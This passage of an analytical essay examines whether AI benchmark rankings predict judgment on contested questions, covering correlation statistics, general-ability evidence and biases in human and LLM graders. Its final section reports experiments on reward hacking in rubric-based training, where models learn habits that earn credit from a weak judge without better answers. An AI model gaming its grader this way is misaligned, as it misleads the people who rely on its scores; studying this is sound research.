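One is noise in the grading. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between the models rather than from chance, such as which grader happened to mark which answer. Random errors make the scores on each test more spread out without adding anything that the two tests have in common, so they lower the correlation:

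observed r = true r × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose two abilities have a true correlation of 0.8, and the tests that measure them have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.48. A test of open questions tends to be less reliable than one graded on narrow criteria, because graders agree less about overall quality, so its correlation with any other measure will look weaker than it is.

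Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but only if they know the reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.48 implies a true correlation of only about 0.57. Researchers need the reliability of a model's average score over all tasks and graders, which can be much higher than that of a single grade, just as 17 professors together graded far more reliably than one. The formula also assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated. If one LLM judge marks both tests and gives higher scores to the same writing style in both, the observed correlation can be too high.

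A narrow range of models also lowers the correlation. Imagine plotting many models, with test A along the bottom and test B up the side, so that the points form a sloping band. Keeping only the models on the far right removes most of the slope and none of the band's thickness. To put this in numbers, call the total variance on test B 1. Test A predicts a part of it equal to r², and the other 1 − r² is scatter. If the spread of the remaining models on test A is only a fraction u of the full spread, the predicted part shrinks to r²u² and the scatter stays the same. The correlation in the narrower group is the square root of the share that test A still predicts, which works out as

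r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the predicted part falls from 0.64 to about 0.06 while the scatter stays at 0.36, so the correlation drops to about 0.37. The calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout. Real benchmarks meet these assumptions only roughly, especially when models score near full marks.

So two tests can have a great deal in common even if their scores correlate at only 0.37 among the best models. But for a user choosing between those models, the score on one test is a weak guide to the score on the other. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 means that the model with the higher score on one test also has the higher score on the other in about 80% of pairs. At 0.37 this falls to 62%, compared with 50% by chance. Correcting for the narrow range of scores therefore helps show whether the tests measure the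 same ability, but the uncorrected correlation is more useful for picking a top model.

Finally, there may be too few models to estimate the correlation precisely. By the standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.48 across ten models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.85, which runs from a weak negative relationship to a strong positive one. With 100 models, the interval would be 0.31 to 0.62. Higher correlations are also uncertain in small samples. For a correlation of 0.8 across ten models, the interval is 0.34 to 0.95. Better tests won't solve this problem, because there are rarely more than about ten leading models at a time. Researchers can partly address it by including older and weaker models, but that widens the range of ability again.

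### The case for a general ability

A serious argument for using a ranking on deliverables to choose a model for other work is that models good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.79 across 421 models. Its data include four economic benchmarks, which correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

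Factor analysis estimates how few hidden quantities could account for such a pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied it to 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% with different data, although up to three factors were stronger than random numbers would produce. For comparison, the general factor in human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40–60%.

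The Epoch Capabilities Index makes practical use of this. Epoch AI takes the scores of 264 models on 59 benchmarks and estimates one number for each model, its capability, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty and its slope. The fitted curve is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates a capability score for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises above that point as capability increases. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. No model has taken all 59 benchmarks, but results on four can be enough for a capability score, which in effect predicts how the model would do on the rest. Those predictions would be poor if abilities were mostly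 independent, but *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that they matched the actual scores very well in an earlier version with 39 benchmarks.

The pattern also extends to some tasks without a reference answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares its own measure of capability with the rankings on LMArena, where people ask a question and vote for the better of two answers. The two agree at 0.70 across 69 models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and finds that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation. That factor remained after the researchers removed whatever a test of reasoning by analogy could predict. Creative skills therefore also seem to rise and fall together, but the ability they share may not be the one that makes a model good at reasoning.

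By this argument, the rankings should carry over to judgment unless it is an unusual ability. Most abilities tested at scale follow the general trend, and analytical judgment depends on knowledge and reading comprehension, which existing benchmarks test.

How strongly a test score supports a conclusion about another ability depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores still rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark data look much the same in both worlds. In a contingent world, though, judgment would fall behind without any sign of it in the other scores if developers neglected it or didn't know how to train it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can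 help answer* (2026) still listed the question of which world we are in as open.

### Top models of the same date

In a primary school, taller children read better because height and reading ability both increase with age. Within a single class, the relationship mostly disappears. Release dates could similarly create correlations between benchmark scores. *The Price of Intelligence* finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If two tests each followed release date that closely and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at roughly 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77, about as high as the averages that Epoch AI and *One Capability or Many?* report. Single benchmarks usually follow release date less closely than a combined measure does, so date is unlikely to explain the whole correlation, but the raw figures can't show how much it leaves unexplained.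 Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own figures, since models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, coding and graduate-level science. He removed the effect of date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Models that beat the trend on one benchmark also tended to beat it on the others. All ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the weakest, between school maths and graduate science, was 0.47. The share of variation that one factor explained fell only from 90% to 77%. So some models are better all round than others of their time.

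But this sample runs from Llama 2 (2023) to the first reasoning models, and it mixes strong models with weak ones. From September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, Krakauer finds a general factor of only 64% on a set of four benchmarks, down from 92% in 2023 and early 2024. He interprets the drop as growing specialisation. It could equally be chance, since the later figure rests on four models, and he acknowledges that he can't confirm it statistically.

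*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on a coding benchmark and on GPQA across 34 leading models. This is strong evidence that the general factor does not disappear among leading models, though 34 is more than a user would seriously consider in any one month. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports more mixed results for forecasting, which takes judgment but can be checked against outcomes. Across 24 models, Epoch's index correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with forecasting scores in one simulated world, but at only 0.18 and 0.34 with two of the scores in another, and neither of those was clearly different from zero.

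Models from different companies also have different strengths. Beneath general capability, Epoch AI found a borderline second pattern that separated models good at agentic tasks (working through many steps with tools) from those good at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and OpenAI's at the other, so Epoch AI called the pattern "Claudiness". General capability matters much more across the full range of models, but when two leading models are nearly equal in general capability, their different strengths could easily decide which is better at a particular kind of work.

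On this evidence, a model near the top of a deliverables ranking will probably handle open questions better than one far below it. The general factor is little help in predicting which of two adjacent models in the top five will handle them better.

### Judgment tests in the data

This evidence is indirect unless the data include tests of judgment, and until recently they mostly didn't. Krakauer's five benchmarks all have answers that a computer can check. A factor analysis of such tests can show that they share an ability, but not that a test outside the set shares it. For example, Haznitrama and colleagues built new tests from ones that psychologists use on people, and across ten models the average score correlated at 0.86 with standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had almost no correlation with those benchmarks (0.09), although it agreed closely with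 another visual puzzle test across six models. With so few models neither number is precise, but an average can evidently correlate with the general factor even when one of its component tests does not.

Epoch's index has since become more varied. Its 59 benchmarks now include GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI deliverables from real freelance projects with human work, and LMCA, which comes much closer to testing analytical judgment. According to Epoch AI, LMCA gives a model a position on a contested topic in a field such as philosophy or AI safety, along with an argument against it, and the model rates how good the argument is. The score is the correlation between the model's ratings and those of human experts. Because the experts don't fully agree with each other, the benchmark's makers estimate that the highest achievable correlation is around 0.85. The index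 therefore now covers judgment, but only barely. LMCA is one benchmark in 59, and it tests whether a model can assess someone else's argument, which is only part of reaching a conclusion from conflicting evidence. Its inclusion also doesn't show that it follows the general factor closely. The correlations between the index and its component benchmarks have a median of 0.90 but go as low as 0.46, even though each component helps determine the index.

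LMCA also makes up 60% of the index presented in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which measures reasoning about questions without verifiable answers. They note that Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were each their company's top performer on many other benchmarks but not on the index. The rankings therefore differ for models that a user might well be choosing between. The formula for a narrow range would lead us to expect this even if both sets of tests measured largely the same ability.

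## What human and AI graders reward

Models could rank differently on deliverables than on open questions because graders reward qualities other than sound judgment. A long, well-formatted or confident memo may win more often than its reasoning deserves. This changes the ranking only where the effect on grades outweighs real differences in judgment. Recent experiments measure several such effects in LLM judges. The evidence on human experts is more limited, and much of it consists of the reasons they give for their choices.

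### The reasons GDPval's experts gave

Patwardhan and colleagues asked GDPval's experts to justify their choices and categorized their reasons. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost to the human professional mostly because they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files they never supplied, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 followed instructions best and was the only one of the four models to lose mainly on formatting, although it and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors.

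The reasons graders give are imperfect evidence of what influenced them. A grader who likes the look of a slide deck may sincerely credit its clear argument. The main categories of reasons were instructions, formatting and accuracy. Weighing conflicting evidence was not among them, perhaps because the tasks seldom required it.

The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Both figures exclude 12 tasks that the automated grader couldn't handle reliably. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Single grades are therefore least dependable for the strongest models, which are the ones a user is likely to be choosing between. In a follow-up, other experts reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings, judged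 it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and judged it acceptable but weaker in the rest.

Some disagreement between graders is only about what counts as a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers dropped one rater whose judgments diverged from the others'. Agreement among the remaining five was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers. When two raters both chose a winner, their agreement averaged 0.68.

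Random disagreement mostly averages out over hundreds of comparisons. A preference that most graders share does not, however many graders a benchmark employs.

### Length, formatting and apparent completeness

Recent tests give mixed support to LLM judges' reputation for favouring long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias (below 0.011) in any of the judges it tested with one pairwise rubric. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with answers lengthened only by repetition. The judge's susceptibility score was 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi, so a judge that is fairly resistant to padding in one language may not be in another.

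*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found the effect slightly reversed. The experiment paired answers of unequal quality and added a cue, such as padding, to either the worse or the better answer. The table shows how often four specialised judges, known as typed decision models, picked the better answer.

| Cue added | No cue | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
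| Padding | 96–100% | 93–100% | 90–95% |
| Citation | 60–72% | 71–85% | 34–45% |
| Emotional tone | 96–100% | 98–100% | 22–49% |

These judges did not favor length. Padding the worse answer won it almost no additional verdicts, and the better answer lost up to ten points when it was padded.

Human experts who have a reference answer don't seem to reward length much either. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) had experts compare paragraph-length answers to questions in fields such as law, medicine and history. A rule based only on length matched the experts' verdicts in 43% of the English comparisons and 53% of the Chinese ones. Three other people with doctorates matched them in 83% and 77%, respectively.

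The best evidence on formatting from professional work is the GDPval experiment in which a longer prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five points. The prompt eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs and cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. The whole gain can't be attributed to formatting, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work against the instructions and avoid wordiness. Still, five points are enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. Formatting should matter much less when the answer is a few paragraphs of plain text, as it often is when someone asks a model about a disputed question.

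Apparent completeness is a more serious problem, because an answer can cover every expected point in the expected form and still be wrong, and LLM judges are poor at noticing. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models judged feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs. They typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar leniency in 12 judges that rated single answers, with ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most answers look strong when there is nothing to compare them with.

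Leniency of this kind shrinks the differences between models. Suppose that model X gives valid answers 80% of the time and model Y 60%, and that a judge accepts 96% of valid answers and 75% of invalid ones. The judge will report

X: 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 91.8%

Y: 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 87.6%

The 20-point gap has shrunk to about four points. The order is still right, but only because the judge is equally lenient with both models. If Y's mistakes looked polished enough for the judge to accept 90% of them, Y's score would rise to 93.6%, above X's. The figures for X and Y are invented, but the acceptance rates in the first calculation are close to those in *Beyond Consensus*.

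The leniency varies with the type of problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were unreliable at spotting safety problems in machine-written financial advice but better at spotting overt harms such as violence. Faulty analysis is more like bad financial advice than violence, because little on the surface shows that it is wrong.

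### Confidence and the grader's own view

A confident tone matters less than one might expect, at least when the judge can tell whether an answer is correct. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik wrote 5,120 short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Half were correct, and both the correct and incorrect answers were split evenly between assertive and hedged styles. A small pilot had suggested that a judge heavily penalised hedging, but that effect almost disappeared once the researchers repaired faulty translations. When scoring one answer at a time, the judge was right in 99.8% of cases, with no meaningful difference between the two styles. When choosing between two equally correct answers, however, it preferred the assertive one.

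Contested questions look more like the second situation. A judge that can't tell which of two conclusions is right may decide by tone instead. This is worrying because good judgment on such questions often requires hedging. The experiment used short facts, though, so the same preference may not hold for long analyses.

Other signs of authority can hurt an answer. In the table above, adding a citation to the better answer cut the share of correct verdicts from 60–72% to 34–45%, and adding one to the worse answer raised that share. The judges evidently counted the citation against whichever answer had it. An emotional tone hurt an answer even more.

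People can ignore style when they see two versions of the same text side by side. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), annotators decided which of two versions a well-calibrated reader should prefer. When the versions differed only in register, such as formality, the annotators nearly always called them equal, with raw agreement of 97.6%. Ordinary grading is harder because two memos on minimum wages differ in hundreds of ways at once, and the grader has to work out which differences matter.

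An LLM judge's own opinion can also affect its grades. Lee and colleagues (2026) gave judges questions with reference answers, some of which they had deliberately replaced with wrong ones, and told the judges to grade against the reference even if it was wrong. Scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge had learned in training. In this experiment, what the judge had learned was usually true, so departing from the reference could be considered reasonable. On a contested question, however, a well-argued memo concluding that job losses are larger might lose points because the judge had learned that they are small. Lee and colleagues did not test contested questions, so this is an extrapolation.

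Human graders may well do the same. The researchers in the immigration experiment described earlier reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and there is no obvious reason they would set those conclusions aside when grading someone else's paper.

### A judge's preference for its own outputs

Earlier studies found that language models recognise their own writing and rate it more highly. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that later work linked this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to whether a model from the judge's own family wrote it. A judge may therefore favour a model from another family if the two write alike.

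GDPval's automated grader, built on GPT-5, shows signs of self-preference. It agreed less with human experts about the work of capable OpenAI models than about the work of other companies' models. Part of the drop can be explained by experts also agreeing less with each other about strong models. But the gap between the automated grader and the experts was wider for OpenAI's models, and Patwardhan and colleagues suggest self-preference as a cause.

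AI judges' preference for their own responses seems to vanish when they have a reference answer. *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions in several languages, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether a response contains the accepted answer. Gemini graded its own responses about as accurately as other models'. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also found no significant self-preference and attributed this to the reference answers. In both cases the judge only had to compare a response with a reference answer, which leaves little room for its preferences to affect the grade.

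Open questions have no answer key, so the usual precaution is to use several AI judges from different companies, as Artificial Analysis does for GDPval-AA. This reduces the effect of any one judge's preference for its own model family, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made when grading health advice. Three other judges from different companies repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across several datasets, the median verdict of the three never beat the best single judge, and on one it trailed by 12.8 points. The comparison slightly favors the best judge, because the researchers picked it using the same data.

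### Grading without a reference answer

Across these results, LLM judges repeatedly appear more reliable when they have a reference answer. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tests what happens without one, in two stages. The first, called calibration, measures the judge's own knowledge of the task it is grading. The second measures how its verdicts change when the prompt includes a reference answer, and whether the reference's position in the prompt matters.

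Across three languages, the judges tended to give credit to incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, though that extreme was not typical. To check whether the reversals were improvements, Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of the decisions with human annotations and found that the changes generally brought the judges closer to the humans. They conclude that anyone who plans to use a judge without references should first test it on a sample that has them.

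Other studies help explain the pattern. In *No Free Labels* (2025), language-model judges without a reference answer agreed closely with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. Giving them references written by experts largely solved the problem. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested two small judges on 4,530 answers to numerical questions about a type of solar cell, about a fifth of them correct. Without the answer key, neither judge could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger judges know more and would presumably do better, but nobody knows the answer to a contested question in the way that one can know the answer to a numerical question.

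A reference answer is also unsuitable for grading when several answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared how different kinds of help affect a judge. It measured balanced accuracy on 500 pairs of answers to questions with one right answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy |
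|---|---|
| Neither background facts nor a reference | 0.645 |
| Background facts | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 |

A reference answer helps a judge partly because a correct answer simply repeats it. When the task was to find errors in summaries, where many different texts can be right, a reference summary led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors. That result is plausible but shaky, because it was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A judge given Dube and Zipperer's review as the reference on minimum wages could easily mark a good memo as wrong for differing from it.

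The middle row of the table is more encouraging. Background facts recovered most of the lost accuracy without giving away the answer, and a grader can supply the relevant studies even when nobody can supply the conclusion. But the facts in this test settled the question, which they don't do when the question is contested.

Long answers are hard to judge even with a reference answer. In *LFQA-E*, where judges always had one, no automatic judge in the main test averaged more than 61% accuracy, against 80% for the human baseline. GPT-5 reached 62.5% in an additional test. The judges rarely called a tie, and even GPT-4o, the best at recognising ties, caught only 9% of the English ones and 15% of the Chinese ones. In the two judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely, most errors came from missing the key points or not penalising irrelevant and false material, and both failures favour a padded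 memo.

### Evidence that AI judges can match people

Two bodies of work are more favourable to AI judges. In a RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of using language models to grade open-ended work. They compared the models' grades with experts' grades on four sets of material, including 235 argumentative essays by American school students and 48 answers to specialised biology questions. The simplest method did best overall. It puts the whole rubric, the question and the answer into one prompt and asks for a score.

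In a small pilot with non-experts, the team had three administrative assistants grade 47 of the essays and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology grade the biology answers. The team measured how far grades were from the experts' scores on average, as a percentage of the scale. On essays, GPT-4.1 with the simple method was about 3 points closer to the experts than the administrative assistants were, a statistically significant difference. On biology, it was 1.5 points closer than the research assistants, which could be due to chance, though the difference was 5.3 points and statistically significant without adjustments for individual graders. The team estimated that the model used less than a thousandth as much time and money.

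No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, has used AI judges for about a year. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, report that two people agree on which of two pupils' essays is better about 85% of the time, and that the AI agrees with people 82–83% of the time. In one assessment, some schools had human judges and others had AI judges, and pupils' results correlated with their earlier ones about equally well in both groups. In Australian schools, the AI's scores rose quickly in the early years and then more slowly, as decades of research on children's writing would predict. Christodoulou reads the largest disagreements after each assessment, and most are human errors, such as pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. She has also tried to trick the AI into giving a weak essay a top mark, so far without success.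 The company sells these assessments, so its evidence deserves some caution, but it has good reason to care whether teachers trust the results.

These judges do well while those in *LFQA-E* do badly, probably mainly because of the material. Essays by pupils of different ages vary enormously, and most adults can tell a strong one from a weak one. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that were close in quality, and comparing two leading AI models is much more like comparing those pairs. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) also found across 20 language tasks that agreement between LLM judges and people depends on which property they are judging, how expert the people are, and whether a human or a model wrote the text. A good record with school essays is therefore weak evidence that a judge can compare two models' analyses of a medical controversy.

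The RAND result shows only that GPT-4.1 came at least as close to expert scores as a few non-experts did. When experts disagree on a question, there is no single expert score to compare against.

### Why agreement is not validity

Agreement between graders is a form of reliability. Christodoulou and Wheadon illustrate how reliability differs from validity with an AI that measures only the length of an essay. Its scores would be perfectly repeatable but would be a poor measure of writing quality. Their strongest evidence, that scores rise with age, doesn't fully exclude this kind of problem. Older children write longer essays as well as better ones, so a word counter's scores would also rise with age.

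The problem gets worse when human graders share the preference. Suppose that a grader's score for a deliverable has three independent parts:

score = quality of reasoning + presentation + random error

All graders reward the first two parts, and only the error differs from one to another. The correlation between two graders is then the share of the variance that comes from reasoning and presentation together. The correlation between one grader's scores and the quality of the reasoning is the square root of the share that comes from reasoning alone. Here are two invented cases:

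| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from reasoning | 60% | 20% |
| Variance from presentation | 20% | 60% |
| Variance from error | 20% | 20% |
| Correlation between two graders | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of one grader's scores with reasoning | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Same, for the average of very many graders | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Agreement between graders is 0.80 in both cases, so it can't show which one is real. An LLM judge with the same tastes as the human graders will also correlate with them at 0.80 in both. Adding graders helps a little because it removes the error, but in the second case even a thousand graders would mostly measure presentation. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to change the presentation while keeping the reasoning fixed, or compare the grades with whether the conclusions later prove right.

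An AI judge's verdicts can be consistent without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* found two commercially deployed judges that gave the same verdict on repeated runs more than 95% of the time, yet had a severe bias towards answers based on their position in the prompt.

AI judges can agree closely on a score even when human examiners disagree about what the answer deserves. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that three human examiners gave one Thai bar examination answer 1, 7 and 8 points, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The candidate had reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the legal provision that decided the case. The examiner who gave 1 point thought this omission left almost nothing worth crediting. The AI judges noticed it too, but they put the answer in the band for correct conclusions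 with acceptable reasoning. The examiners' scores differ because the case raises a real question about how much a right conclusion is worth without its main reason. The AI judges' close agreement makes them look more dependable than the examiners, but it doesn't resolve that question.

### Tetlock's experts

Forecasts, unlike most analytical work, can be checked against later events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Over about two decades he collected tens of thousands of their forecasts, each with a probability, and compared them with what happened. On average the experts did little better than someone who assigned equal chances to every outcome, and simple statistical rules beat them. Roughly 15% of the events they had called impossible took place.

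Experts' confidence and prominence were poor indicators of their accuracy. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and qualify their conclusions. The hedgehogs made bolder forecasts and were less accurate, especially in long-term forecasts within their own specialities. The experts whom the media sought out most were also more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

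Editors and audiences who choose a pundit are, in effect, grading analysis without a reference answer. Tetlock's results suggest that they reward the wrong thing and can do so for years without finding out. The comparison with professional graders is imperfect. Fame may make pundits overconfident, in which case the media didn't select them for overconfidence. Television also rewards entertainment, whereas a GDPval expert spends an average of 109 minutes on a first assessment of a deliverable and has no reason to want to be entertained. The finding suggests that experienced people can prefer worse judgment for a long time when nobody checks its accuracy, but it doesn't show how often professional graders do so.

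### What the usual safeguards leave

Benchmark makers commonly defend against these biases by splitting the rubric into small criteria, hiding who wrote each answer, and controlling for length.

Tone and polish are less likely to sway a judge when each criterion is small. A judge that only has to decide whether a memo names publication bias will usually get it right, however the memo sounds. But splitting up a rubric can make LLM judges less accurate. In the RAND study, using criteria that a model had derived from the original rubric raised GPT-4.1's average error from 9.8% to 23.5% on a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, though it barely changed the model's error on essays. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that when judges explained their verdicts, marking each criterion separately lowered the judges' scores in every language tested, by between 1.0 points in Yoruba and 4.9 in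 Urdu. Separate marking worked better on the RAND biology questions, for which experts had written concrete lists of what an answer should contain. It cut the error of a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26.3% to 15.5%, but didn't help GPT-4.1. So the method suits questions where an expert can list in advance what the answer should contain, which isn't possible for open questions.

Hiding the author's name prevents a grader from rewarding a brand, but it doesn't hide the style. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person, which could identify them to graders. An LLM judge that favours familiar text can do so without knowing which model wrote it.

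Length control can mean a word limit or a statistical estimate of which answer would have won if both had been equally long. Either one stops a model from gaining votes by padding. But a statistical correction can also penalize answers that are longer because they cover more of the evidence. A word limit doesn't control what a model writes within it, so a 300-word answer could give the definitions and recommendations that graders expect, or it could explain why two reviews disagree.

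The first minimum-wage memo, which counted 36 studies twice, would pass all three safeguards. No criterion in the original rubric covered the mistake, the author's name was irrelevant, and the memo was the shorter of the two. To catch the error, a grader would have to suspect that the two reviews overlap and compare their lists of studies. A human expert with two hours might do that, and an LLM judge could do it in seconds, but only if it had the lists and something prompted it to compare them.

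## How training on graded tasks can raise scores without improving judgment

When developers use a biased grader only to evaluate models, it can misrank them. If they also use it to train a model, the model can adapt to the grader's mistakes, and its scores may rise without its judgment improving.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the kinds of attempt that earn the most reward more likely. This works especially well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. In an early study, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended the method to open-ended medical and science questions by using rubric scores as the reward. For each question:

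1. The model in training, a small one called Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers.
2. An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, checks each answer against the question's rubric, which has 7 to 20 criteria.
3. A program combines these verdicts into a weighted score, much as in PRBench. This score is the reward.
4. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group.
5. It adjusts the model so that answers like the better ones become more likely and answers like the worse ones less likely.

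The comparison in step 4 is

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the best answer has an advantage of +1.4, the worst −1.4 and the middle two 0.

Only differences between answers in the group affect training, so a criterion has no effect if every answer meets it or if none does. For example, if none of the 16 answers to a question about minimum wages mentions that two reviews share studies, a criterion for mentioning this can't reward any of them.

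In Gunjal and colleagues' study, the best training method had a judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score. Models trained this way did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physicians' rubrics, and 7% better on GPQA Diamond than models trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. The judge, GPT-4o mini, also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from the model adapting to the judge's preferences. GPQA has an answer key, so this is less likely to explain the gain there.

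### A simple model of score and quality

Suppose that an answer's score has two parts:

score = quality + grader error

Grader error here means any credit or penalty that the answer's quality doesn't justify, including credit for presentation. Measure both parts from the model's average answer, and assume that they are independent and follow bell curves with equal variance. An answer with a score of +3 then has an expected quality of +1.5, because on average half of a high score comes from quality and half from a lucky error. In general,

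expected quality = score × (variance of quality ÷ variance of score)

With a more accurate grader, whose error variance is a quarter of the variance in quality, the expected quality would be 3 × 0.8 = +2.4.

So picking the highest-scoring answers from an existing set improves quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Training can do worse than this because it changes how the model writes. If the judge consistently over-credits some habit, training will strengthen that habit. The same rise in score can therefore mean very different things:

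| Source of the higher score | Change in error | Change in quality | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking high-scoring answers | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3 |
| A habit that only fools the grader | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| A habit that also harms the answer | +4 | −1 | +3 |

This can also change rankings. A model with a quality of +1 and an error of +2 would outrank one with a quality of +2 and an error of +0.5.

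### Experiments on exploiting the grader

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns more reward without doing better at what the reward is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by training a version of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini graded the answers in some training runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, graded them in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies regraded the answers with the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the training.

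With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% at the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion.

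Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that performance can also decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge, then tested it on questions from other benchmarks. On medical questions, GPT-4o mini's score climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge can't explain why the scores diverged, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally.

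As a remedy, the team left out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that no single criterion always earned a reward. Leaving out about half the criteria only partly solved the problem, reducing the fall in science from 21.5 points to 16.4.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. After giving a judge known biases, they could reliably reproduce the split between reward and quality.

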